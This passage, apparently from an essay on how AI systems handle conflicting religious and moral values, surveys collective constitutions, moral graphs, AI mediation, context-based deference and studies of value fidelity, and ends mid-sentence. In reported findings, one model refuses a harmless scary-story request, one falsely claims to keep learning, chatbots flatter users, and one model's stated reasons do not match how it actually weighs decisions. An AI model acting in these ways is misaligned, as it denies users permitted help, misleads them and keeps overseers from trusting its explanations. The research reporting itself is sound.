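Sunstein accepts that such abstract agreements are sometimes necessary. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) calls them crucial to writing constitutions, where people can endorse "freedom of speech" without settling what it covers. But these agreements postpone the dispute. Almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, yet people still disagree about abortion. Sunstein warned that deciding what such a principle means falls to "people who were not parties to the agreement", and in an AI system that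 task falls to the model.

### A constitution by public vote

In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the developer gives a model a written list of principles. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace some of the human ratings in preference training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the list. The team, from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, followed the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than try to identify the one true moral theory.

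The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website for large-scale deliberation, to vote on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own to the 21 the researchers supplied. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not fulfill.

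Software then sorted the participants into opinion groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = the product, over all groups g, of the share of group g that agrees with s.

The score is again the Nash product, here applied to the groups' agreement rates with equal weights. Suppose the larger of two groups contains two thirds of the people. A statement that everyone in the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one support has 80 percent support overall but scores 0.40. A statement that 70 percent of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher. A group can veto a statement by rejecting it unanimously, because the product is then zero.

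The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution at the time. They merged overlapping statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions, which left 75 principles. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The models performed about equally well on language and math tests, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Only about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, on presenting all sides and on access for people with disabilities. But the public's model was two to three percentage points worse at reproducing each political group's opinions. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If they are right, much of what Americans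 agreed on was how an AI should behave when they disagree, and that agreement does not resolve their disagreements.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The product formula reduces the majority's power, but only in favor of groups that the software identifies, and it identified two. If 20 members of a small religion belong to an opinion group of 400, they can lower that group's agreement rate by at most five percentage points, however strongly they object.

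### The moral graph

People can vote for the same sentence and mean different things by it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, made this objection to Collective Constitutional AI and complained that the top-ranked statements were often vapid. One of the public's 75 principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

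Their alternative begins with an interview. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three deliberately difficult questions. One question came from a "Christian girl" who was considering an abortion. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked participants what an AI should pay attention to when answering, and sometimes asked about choices they had made in their own lives. It turned the replies into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. One card about honesty might include noticing how one's words could be misread, and another might include distinguishing facts from speculation.

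GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. These arrows form the moral graph. The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Votes accumulate along the arrows, so if people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the votes for A over B also help D.

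The process took a median of 15 minutes per person and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought their own value's place in the graph was fair. Among women who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose toward the top as the researchers counted more arrows, although it slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. The result is promising but covers only one value on one question.

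GPT-4 strongly influenced the agreement because it wrote the cards and the stories, and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story might sway people. They left out the conflicts they could not resolve, about 4 percent of the total, and did not test a model trained on the graph.

Religious duties pose a more basic problem. When participants offered a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to enable. Wei Yuansong asked nearly the same question about Buddhist monasteries, and his answer had no place for monks. Klingefjord and colleagues compared the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" with a value card about finding people with more wisdom and life experience. A believer who thinks that the leader has authority over her may not accept another wise and experienced person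 as a substitute. In the team's favor, participants who began with ideological statements were just as likely as others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about. But a person can agree with every word on a card and still think that she has to obey the rule.

### The Habermas Machine

A group can also agree on a text written for its own members. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system that drafts such texts in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

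The system works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group, typically five people, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
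4. The members rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. In 75 groups, one member acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more when the researchers controlled for length. In three further sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time.

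Members approved the wording, and surveys before and after showed that their own positions also moved closer together. This did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, the first drafts reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised drafts gave the minority more weight than its share. This is some of the best evidence that shared wording need not be the majority's wording.

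However, the researchers had chosen questions about British public policy and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. People who change their minds about the voting age in fifteen minutes may not do so about a religious commandment. The follow-up essay also raises the concern that the model may predict the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English less accurately, which would misrepresent their views. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI to support the human and relational side of deliberation. This matters for the family planning a funeral, because their relationships will continue afterwards. If the relatives accept a text because a machine found it, they may miss the conversation in which one side learns why the other cannot bear the thought of cremation.

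### From agreed words to a hard case

The Habermas Machine could probably write a statement that every relative endorses, such as that the dead man deserves a dignified farewell that honors both sides of the family. But the agent would still have to book either a grave or a crematorium. Because it has to act, it cannot leave the words ambiguous the way guests at a Javanese slametan can.

Even a model that only talks has to interpret its principles. The public's constitution includes a principle to prefer the response that is "least scary". When a tester asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the model with Anthropic's constitution began to tell one. It is very unlikely that the participants meant to rule out horror stories. Another principle favors responses that indicate learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model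 replied that it was continuously learning and getting smarter, although truthfulness is a repeated requirement in the same constitution. Because the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the models, the examples do not show how often such readings occur, but they do show how easily a model can interpret an agreed principle in a way that few people intended.

The question about assisted dying is harder. Under the public's principles, the model should respect human autonomy, discourage self-harm, be as law-abiding as possible and reflect all sides. A supporter and an opponent of assisted dying could both accept these principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included the principles independently of one another and left the trade-offs to the model. The statements that failed for lack of consensus included one that an AI should put the common good above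 individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The selection method removed both sides of a basic moral conflict, so the constitution has no guidance on it.

It is also uncertain whether a model will follow a principle in its constitution. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate it. In one example of the difficulty, Klingefjord and colleagues asked Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, to pick the principle most relevant to each turn of a conversation with a parent whose son refused to take his Ritalin. When the parent felt overwhelmed, the model picked a principle about supporting life, liberty and personal security. It is hard to say what answer that principle requires.

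Developers can reduce this problem by seeking agreement on cases, as Sunstein would advise. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI revised some passages and left others alone. The exercise tested agreement on actual answers, where agreement matters to users. But the company selected the prompts and decided which disagreements would lead to changes. People who agree on many cases may also disagree on the next one, and they will then need a principle to settle it.

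AI agents have to finish a task. For them, *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) proposes deciding in advance how a dispute will end. Separate agents would represent different roles and criticize each other's claims. If they could not find a synthesis, an arbitrator would decide or the system would refer the matter to a person. Ratto and colleagues have not yet tested the design. For the funeral, referral seems clearly better than another round of drafting, as long as it happens before the agent books anything.

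### Duties that few people share

Principles that almost every tradition already holds, such as honesty and kindness, are the most likely to win broad support, and duties particular to one tradition are the least likely. Most people would have no reason to think of a Jain's refusal to eat onions, and no majority will vote for an AI that takes account of it. For example, one of the researchers' opening statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives, but none of the 75 principles in the American public's constitution mentions them. Anthropic's own constitution, written by its employees, had several principles on the subject.

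Defenders reply that a common core is a minimum and was never meant to replace the traditions. The declaration rejects a single unified religion, acknowledges that consensus on many disputed questions would be hard to reach, and urges each community of faith to formulate its own specific ethics. The Parliament of the World's Religions (2018) describes the text as a living document, open to revision, and it now has a fifth directive, on sustainability. Huang and colleagues similarly present their constitution as the work of one public and suggest repeating the process with others.

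This is a good reply, but not everyone keeps to it. In the main text of the declaration, the signers say they do not wish to gloss over serious differences between religions. But the introduction, which an editorial committee added for publicity, says that people must "sink our narrow differences". A Jain's rule about onions could easily count as a narrow difference. Believing that the core contains everything important in each religion is a form of supersession.

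A developer can avoid this by leaving in place any duty that the core does not address. The core would then forbid the agent to deceive or humiliate any guest, and the Jain guest's own rules would still determine what she can eat. But the agent cannot learn those rules from the core, so the guest, the host or someone who knows her tradition has to supply them.

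## The case for deferring by context

Many religious duties bind only some people, and often only at certain times. Jewish law does not ask non-Jews to keep kosher. Catholic priests have duties that lay Catholics do not, and a Muslim who is ill or traveling may postpone the Ramadan fast. People who accept such duties usually accept that others have different ones. An AI that defers by context can apply each duty only to the people who have it.

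Suppose an AI assistant schedules meetings for thousands of offices. Muslims want to be free for midday prayers on Friday, observant Jews do not work on Saturday, and many Christians keep Sunday free. The average of the three days is Saturday, which suits only the observant Jews. A vote would give everyone the largest group's day. An assistant that follows each person's calendar can protect all three days, so it respects more people than any single policy could. It also doesn't have to decide which day is really holy, or find a principle behind all three. Similarly, in Huiyuan's defense of the monks and Bastide's closed compartments, a person's role or the occasion determined which rules applied.

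Deferring by context works because the assistant can treat each calendar separately. At a dinner for guests with different values, an agent can defer to every guest if it orders individually plated meals, but not if it orders a single buffet.

### Duties specific to a context

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), IBM researcher Kush Varshney bases his version of the argument on Hindu ethics. He starts from a distinction between two kinds of duty. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is common to everyone and includes telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is specific to a context and depends on a person's station, skills, family and relationships. A soldier may believe in not harming others and still kill enemy soldiers in battle. A doctor may believe in truthfulness and still lie to a patient to prevent shock.

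Varshney objects to companies that train one set of values into a closed model and sell it worldwide. He calls this moral absolutism and compares the companies to colonial powers. Even a value that seems beyond dispute, such as harmlessness, leaves open who must not be harmed. He wants models that communities can tune to their own values at a price they can afford. One of his examples is Jacaranda Health, which trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on another 322 million tokens (word fragments) of Kiswahili and then taught it to answer questions about health and farming in East Africa.

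He relies on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, for low-cost tuning. A network's weights are numbers arranged in large grids. LoRA leaves a grid W unchanged and adds a correction, so the model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. A community can afford to train such a correction, called an adapter, and many communities can share a library of them.

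In Varshney's design, a controller chooses which adapter or combination of adapters to apply to each request. The controller could be a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an option for each situation, receives a score, and gradually learns which options score well in which situations. If the user gives the score, the controller will learn to pick whichever values please the user. Varshney also acknowledges that researchers have no ready benchmarks for harms specific to one context. For conflicts between contextual values, he points to methods from social choice theory, so the hardest cases would still involve blending values.

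His account of duty also has a weakness. Many patients would object to the doctor's lie, so the doctor's role and the patient's wishes can support different rules. The idea of "station" is more troublesome. Critics of Hindu ethics point to the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. Varshney reports this criticism and sides with reformers who think Hinduism can be separated from caste. They may be right, but any theory that derives duties from roles needs a way to criticize those roles.

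### A patchwork of norms

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, reach a similar position without relying on a religious tradition. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome …*, they doubt what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics. They think developers should plan for disagreements that never end.

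Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a quilt. Each community is a patch with its own norms, and conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch the patches together. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together without sharing values if they follow the legislature's rules. An AI therefore needs to behave appropriately in each patch, and when it gives offense, it has usually broken a local norm rather than a universal one. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that coercion and inertia, as well as consent, hold communities together, so an arrangement without open conflict may still be unfair, as the Javanese village may have been.

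Their practical complaint is that a model without context has to be bland. If a designer does not know whether the model is talking to one person in a quiet library or a group in a casino, the safest choice is whatever would offend nobody in the library. The model then lacks the warmth that a grieving person needs and the daring that a comedy writer wants. They propose four principles:

- **Contextual grounding:** AI systems get much more information about the situation they are in.
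- **Community customization:** communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use.
- **Continual adaptation:** the systems keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** authority is spread among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes how the second principle could work. A company would build a general model with basic safeguards, and communities and app developers would adapt their own copies. A comedy-writing app for a religiously conservative country would then differ from one for a liberal country.

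These basic safeguards are hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always carry the moral assumptions of the people who write them. If so, the company that writes the safeguards imposes some of its own morality on every context. This may be unavoidable, but it means that deferring by context still needs a common minimum that somebody has to defend.

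They also claim more than the case for deference requires when they say that norms about what counts as a fact depend on culture as much as other norms do. An AI can follow a community's rules on fasting without adopting its beliefs about disease. In South Africa, an adapter that taught a community's belief that witchcraft causes AIDS could lead to deaths.

### Ways to supply the context

The simplest method is to tell the model which value system to use. An operator can write that the model is a study assistant in an Orthodox Jewish school, or a user can ask for an answer according to the Hanafi school of Islamic law. This takes almost no effort, and the person giving the instruction knows which value system applies. But an instruction only works if the model has already learned the tradition, and a short prompt leaves out most of what a member of that tradition knows.

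Training separate models can supply more of that knowledge. Modular Pluralism, which Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, pairs a large general model with smaller models, each trained on the writings of one community. Each smaller model writes a comment on the question, and the next step depends on the kind of pluralism the developer wants. For an Overton answer, the large model summarizes the comments. For a steerable answer, it bases its reply on the comment that best fits the requested perspective. For a distributional answer, the system combines the smaller models' probabilities for each answer, weighted by the communities' shares of the population. Wu and Bodhwani cite Modular Pluralism as an example of pursuing more than one of these aims.

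A developer can add a community by training one more small model, without retraining the large one, which makes the method attractive for small religions. However, a community's writings come from the members who write, and the large model still chooses among the comments or condenses them.

Personalization applies the same idea to one person. For example, the model remembers that a user keeps kosher and stops suggesting shrimp. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a separate aim from pluralism, because predicting one person's preferences does not show that a model represents a group fairly. Leibo and colleagues add that a personal setting no longer governs once other people are involved. Someone may program an assistant to use slurs in private, but the group's norms apply when it talks to anyone else. Likewise, the host's assistant at the dinner should not apply the host's diet to the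 guests, however well it knows that diet.

If nobody has stated the context, the model can infer it. Leibo and colleagues suggest using the user's region and social role, the type of app, the news and any holidays that day. People also adjust their behavior to someone's age, gender and race, and a model that ignores these can make mistakes. The paper's example is automated filters, which often rate posts by drag queens as highly toxic because the posts contain words that are insults elsewhere but affectionate in that community. But the same information can teach a model to discriminate, and much of it is private. For privacy, Leibo and colleagues recommend the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's test of whether a flow of information suits the setting it came from. A user who mentions a Bible study group while asking for help with a calendar has not agreed to have her bank's chatbot treat her as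 a Christian. In a country that punishes people for leaving their religion, even a correct guess could put the user in danger.

### What operators and users may change

Steering needs limits, because a model that can take on any perspective can also take on a vicious one. Leibo and colleagues note that a prompt can make a model act like a righteous person or a psychopath. Developers therefore fix some rules and leave others open.

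In OpenAI's chain of command, only the Model Spec can set rules at the top ("root") level, and neither developers nor users can change them. According to Mowshowitz, users can explicitly override the principles OpenAI places at user level. Guidelines are weaker still, and context alone can be enough to override them. The October 2026 revision adds several pages on using context, which tell the model not to overgeneralize from what it knows about a user, override the details of a request, or reveal private information.

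OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company prefers this arrangement to training models to serve humanity's good directly. If models obeyed only instructions OpenAI thought were good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This is a strong argument for deference in general, but it applies less well to the root rules, where OpenAI makes that judgment for everyone.

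Anthropic's constitution has similar layers. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators can change or restrict Claude's default behavior within them, and users can adjust it further where the operator allows. But operators may not turn Claude against the users it serves. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, point them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. No instruction can lift the hard constraints, a short list that includes a ban on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

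The constitution also removes an apparent conflict between deference and honesty. Answering within a framework that is clear from the context does not count as lying, so Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. As a tutor in a Catholic school, Claude can say what the Church teaches about assisted dying, but it has to answer truthfully if a student asks whether everyone agrees.

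Both documents mainly rank the people who give instructions. In the funeral case, that ranking includes the relative who hired the agent but not the relatives on the other side. The Model Spec does ask models to consider the circumstances of those affected, as Newsroom America reports, but this gives the other relatives some protection and no say in what the agent does. OpenAI also moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from root level to user level, a change Mowshowitz regrets. The person giving instructions can now override that principle, which is important when the agent acts for one side of a family.

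### Testing whether models follow stated values

Telling a model to adopt a perspective may change its answers without making them faithful to that perspective. Wu and Bodhwani stress this distinction because a model can respond strongly to a group's name while exaggerating how much the group differs from others. In an early test published in 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model to answer as people in a particular country would. Its answers moved closer to that country's survey results but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make the answers resemble those of its speakers, which is a reason not to infer values from language.

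*Whose Alignment?*, a study from May 2026, looked at organizations instead of countries. It asked whether a model weighs the facts of a case as the organization does, and not only whether it reaches the same decision. For each organization and each model, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts decisions from the facts. The formula gives each fact a weight, so each decision-maker ends up with a list of weights. They then compared the lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

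cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

A value of 1 means the two give the facts the same relative weights, 0 means the weights are unrelated, and −1 means they are exactly opposed. If a bank weighs income and savings 3 to 1 and a model weighs them 1 to 3, the similarity is 0.6.

The first organization was the European Court of Human Rights. Ten models judged 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial, and the court had found violations in half of them. Without guidance, the models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither a model's price nor its general test scores predicted its similarity. The researchers then told the models which facts the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63. Models that weighted the facts more like the court did also tended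 to be more accurate. So a clear description of an institution's standards can work very well, at least when the institution has published its reasoning for decades.

The second test used historical consumer credit decisions in Germany, with equal numbers of good and bad risks. The five models' accuracy ranged from 44 to 54 percent, while the formula fitted to the bank's own decisions reached 71.5 percent. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 52.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 48.3 percent, but DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent. An organization that looked only at accuracy might think the two were interchangeable.

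This shows that similar accuracy can hide different values, though the example is less striking than it looks because, with equal numbers of good and bad risks, rejecting everyone and approving everyone both score 50 percent. These models were mostly failing at the task, in different directions. A more worrying case would be two models that both perform well. Suppose two advisers in a Catholic hospital recommend against a procedure, one because of Church teaching and the other because of the medical risk. They will agree until a safer version of the procedure appears, which gives only the second adviser a reason to reconsider.

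Describing the bank's policy barely helped, and no model's similarity rose above 0.21. The models adopted ordinary financial criteria, and the average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But they did not follow the bank's weighting of sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. Four of the five gave foreign-worker status less weight after learning the bank's policy.

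*Whose Alignment?* leaves open whether the models were resisting discrimination or were simply unable to adopt an unfamiliar policy. The models did adopt the financial criteria, which points somewhat toward resistance. Most people would welcome that resistance in a bank, but a religious institution might meet it too if it had a rule that treats men and women differently, such as a rule about who may lead prayers. Operators could not detect the resistance by reading the model's explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57 percent of cases, but gave it little weight in its decisions.

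### How often a wrong guess is acceptable

Deferring pays off when the AI identifies the right context and can do serious harm when it does not. A simple calculation shows how reliable the identification has to be. Let a correct match be worth 1, let a wrong match cost L, and let a blend be worth b, whoever the user is. If p is the chance of a wrong match, then deferring is worth on average

(1 − p) − pL = 1 − p(1 + L).

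This is more than b when

p < (1 − b) / (1 + L).

With b = 0.6 and L = 3, deferring is better if the AI is wrong less than 10 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but whether deferring is better depends on the task.

| Task | Value of a blend (b) | Cost of an error (L) | Deferring wins below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a text to a student, who can easily correct the AI | 0.3 | 0.5 | 47% |
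| The example above | 0.6 | 3 | 10% |
| A condolence message, where general words do nearly as well | 0.9 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Choosing a funeral rite, where doing nothing is worth 0 | 0 | 20 | 4.8% |

A country or a language rarely identifies someone's religion this reliably. About 80 percent of people in India's 2011 census were Hindu, so an AI that treated every user in India as Hindu would be wrong about one time in five. In the 10 percent example, it would score 0.2, far below the blend's 0.6. Even when the AI guesses the religion correctly, it can stereotype the user by applying an imagined typical member's values to them. It still wouldn't know what to serve a Hindu user for dinner, for example, because many Hindus eat meat and many others do not.

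The average error rate can also be low when the AI is often wrong about a minority. Suppose that the AI is wrong about 5 percent of users in the majority and 60 percent of users in a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population. Its overall error rate is 7.75 percent, below the 10 percent threshold. But members of the minority, perhaps converts or children of mixed marriages, get an average of −1.4, when a blend would have given them 0.6. A developer should therefore check the threshold separately for each group it can identify, and expect the worst results among people who fit no group neatly.

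In many cases the AI can ask the user which context applies. Asking is worth 1 − c if the answer reveals the right context, where c is the user's lost time and annoyance. Asking is better than guessing whenever c < p(1 + L), where p is the AI's chance of error. With L = 3 and c = 0.05, the AI should ask when that chance exceeds 1.25 percent. Guessing silently is best only when the AI is almost certain or when the question itself does harm, for example by pressing people to declare their faith. A caterer avoids this harm by asking guests what they cannot eat, but not why.

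### Deference and flattery

An AI that tries to match the user's values may end up matching the user's wishes instead. Suppose a user says he is Catholic and asks whether he may skip Sunday Mass to watch a football match. A faithful answer from within his tradition is that he is obliged to attend and that football is not a good enough excuse. A flattering answer, such as that God will surely understand, may get a better rating, so a system that learns from approval will drift toward it.

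Leibo and colleagues note that many chatbots already produce answers that fit users' stated beliefs. They worry most about companion chatbots, which have a commercial reason to agree with their users. If a user tells a chatbot extremist jokes and it joins in, he may conclude that his community accepts them. They suggest that a companion chatbot should represent the norms of wider society as well as its user's preferences, and should be willing to point out when the user's language would hurt others. This reduces flattery but also gives the chatbot a standard that the user did not choose.

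*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests a way for the user to keep control. It endorses the same four principles as Leibo and colleagues, and distinguishes guidance that a user has authorized from guidance that someone has imposed. A person can ask an AI to help her live by her long-term commitments even when she would rather ignore them. The Catholic user, for example, might have asked the AI last month to hold him to his religious duties. The AI would then be deferring to him by refusing to flatter him on Sunday. Without such a request, the AI can still state the rule accurately and leave him to decide what to do.

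Developers can test whether a model is following a tradition or the user's wishes by giving it the same question from the same tradition and changing only the answer the user seems to want. If the model's account of the rule changes, it is following the user's wishes.

### When two contexts claim the same act

Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker's community and the couple's both have norms that apply to the cake, so telling an AI to follow local norms does not help. If the bakery's ordering agent follows the baker's norms and the couple's shopping agent follows the couple's, the dispute remains unresolved. Leibo and colleagues leave such cases to courts, legislatures and negotiation.

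Courts have a well-developed method for a similar problem. When a case involves several countries, a court first decides which country's law governs, and only then applies that law to the dispute. These choice-of-law rules usually work in three steps:

1. The court classifies the question, for example as one about land, a contract or an inheritance.
2. It looks up the connecting factor for that kind of question. For land, this is usually the place where the land lies. For a contract, it is usually the law that the parties chose.
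3. It applies the law that the factor selects, unless the result would clearly violate the basic public policy of the court's own country.

Under the European Union's Succession Regulation of 2012, for instance, an inheritance is normally governed by the law of the country where the person habitually lived at death. People can instead choose the law of their nationality in a will. A judge applying the rule does not have to decide whether French or German law treats children more fairly. The rule is also set before the death, so the heirs cannot write it to suit themselves.

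An AI developer could write similar rules for agents. For a funeral, the agent would first look for the dead man's recorded wishes. If there were none, it would look at the religion he practiced, and then turn to whoever has the legal right to decide. The religion of the relative who hired the agent would not count. This is better than obeying the user because it gives both sides a reason to accept the result before they know what it is.

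The method still requires moral judgment. Someone has to choose the connecting factors, and a tradition in which the family owes the dead a certain rite may reject a rule that puts individual wishes first. Classification can also decide a case. If the wedding cake is classified as a commercial service, antidiscrimination law may govern it, but if it is classified as expression, the baker's freedom of speech may govern instead. The public policy exception resembles the common minimum that Leibo and colleagues need, and both raise the question of who sets them.

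People can also change their context to get a different rule. India applies different marriage laws to different religious communities, and Muslim law allows a man more than one wife. Some Hindu husbands converted to Islam to marry again without divorcing. In *Sarla Mudgal v. Union of India* (1995), India's Supreme Court held that these second marriages were void because the first marriage still bound the husband under Hindu law. An AI has little reason to worry if a user changes the religion they claim when it is only answering questions, but it should be more careful when it acts and the change takes away something another person was relying on, as it did for the first wives.

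Even good rules don't settle every case. The dead man may have left no instructions and attended both a temple and a church, and two relatives may have an equal legal right to decide. Then no connecting factor selects one side, and an agent that proceeded would itself be choosing the rite.

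## The case for exposing the conflict

When neither a person's stated values nor the setting determines which value system an AI should follow, the AI can tell the person that they face a choice and explain the options. Suppose a woman with a terminal illness asks whether assisted dying is wrong. The answer will shape how she lives and dies, and thoughtful people who agree on every medical fact still disagree about it. Supporters of this approach argue that an AI that answers yes or no takes over a decision that belongs to her.

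Blending the two views also takes the decision away from the woman, but less visibly. The AI might reply that assisted dying is acceptable in extreme cases with strict safeguards. This sounds like a cautious middle position, but it rejects both the view that nobody may intentionally end an innocent life and the view that a competent adult needs no one's permission to die. The woman can't object to a choice if she doesn't know the AI made one. The AI also hides a choice if it guesses from a remark about church that she wants a Catholic answer and gives one without saying so.

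An AI that describes the disagreement can also say something that people on every side accept as true. A Catholic and an atheist may disagree about assisted dying, but both can check that the Catholic Church forbids it, and why. The AI can report this without weighting the value systems or finding principles they share. It also does less damage if its developer is wrong about ethics, because users who have seen the alternatives can reject the view the developer favors.

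### The principled pluralist proposal

*My Manifesto on AI and Religion*, from the evangelical Christian network The Gospel Coalition, is addressed to the companies that build the leading models. It proposes a way to handle questions about religious doctrine, and its main example is "Did Jesus rise from the dead?"

A model could treat a religious claim as true or false and judge it on the evidence in its training data. The author warns Christians who would welcome a verdict in their favor that the same method might declare Muhammad or Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, a true prophet. A model could instead report what Christians, Muslims, Jews and skeptics each say, which the author compares to a "COEXIST" bumper sticker. He or she sees some merit in this approach but thinks it pleases nobody. Several traditions have to share a few hundred words, and the format suggests they have roughly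 equal merit.

Under the author's "principled pluralist framework," the answer would have three parts:

1. The opening says that the question is about Christianity and that the answer comes from the perspective of adherents of the historic Christian faith.
2. Several hundred words set out the arguments for the resurrection that Christians generally accept, including their replies to skeptics.
3. The closing offers to continue from the perspective of another religion or of a skeptic.

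The author would use this format only for basic teachings on which a religion's members strongly agree. On other teachings, the model would say that members disagree and would summarize their views. The author also wants companies to get better training material, such as glossaries and creeds, from top scholars of each religion. Models can mix up the different meanings that traditions give to a word such as "atonement."

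Someone who wants to understand Christianity would learn much more from such an answer than from one line in a list. But the framework defers to one tradition at least as much as it exposes the conflict, because the model answers from whichever tradition the question is about, and the user learns only that other perspectives are available. The wording can therefore decide the answer. "Was Jesus the son of God?" would get a Christian reply and "Was Jesus a prophet of Islam?" a Muslim one, although both questions concern the same dispute. "Is assisted dying wrong?" is not about any one religion, so a model following the framework would have no basis for choosing a perspective.

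### Company rules on contested questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to describe disagreement by default when a question depends on values. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says its models should answer politically and culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Under the 2025 Model Spec, models should simply answer questions that evidence can settle, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, they should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though they should point out that people around the world condemn slavery and genocide. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 revision keeps objectivity as the default.

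In its constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across deep moral divides and is reticent about personal opinions at work. If a user asks for its opinion on a divisive issue, Claude may decline to give it while admitting that it has one. It should also be willing to argue for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that their supporters would recognize. This reticence applies to questions like the ethics of abortion, on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should still state well-established facts plainly, even to people who dislike them.

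OpenAI also wants its models to help people think decisions through. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says the model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. Religious conflicts are often difficult because further reflection may lead a believer in either direction.

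### Measuring how many views an answer covers

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find their own views in a model's answers. They recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, and gave each person three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. For each question, participants wrote down their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on statements by other participants. Software then grouped people by their votes, and each group counted as one viewpoint.

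An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented." The coverage of an answer is

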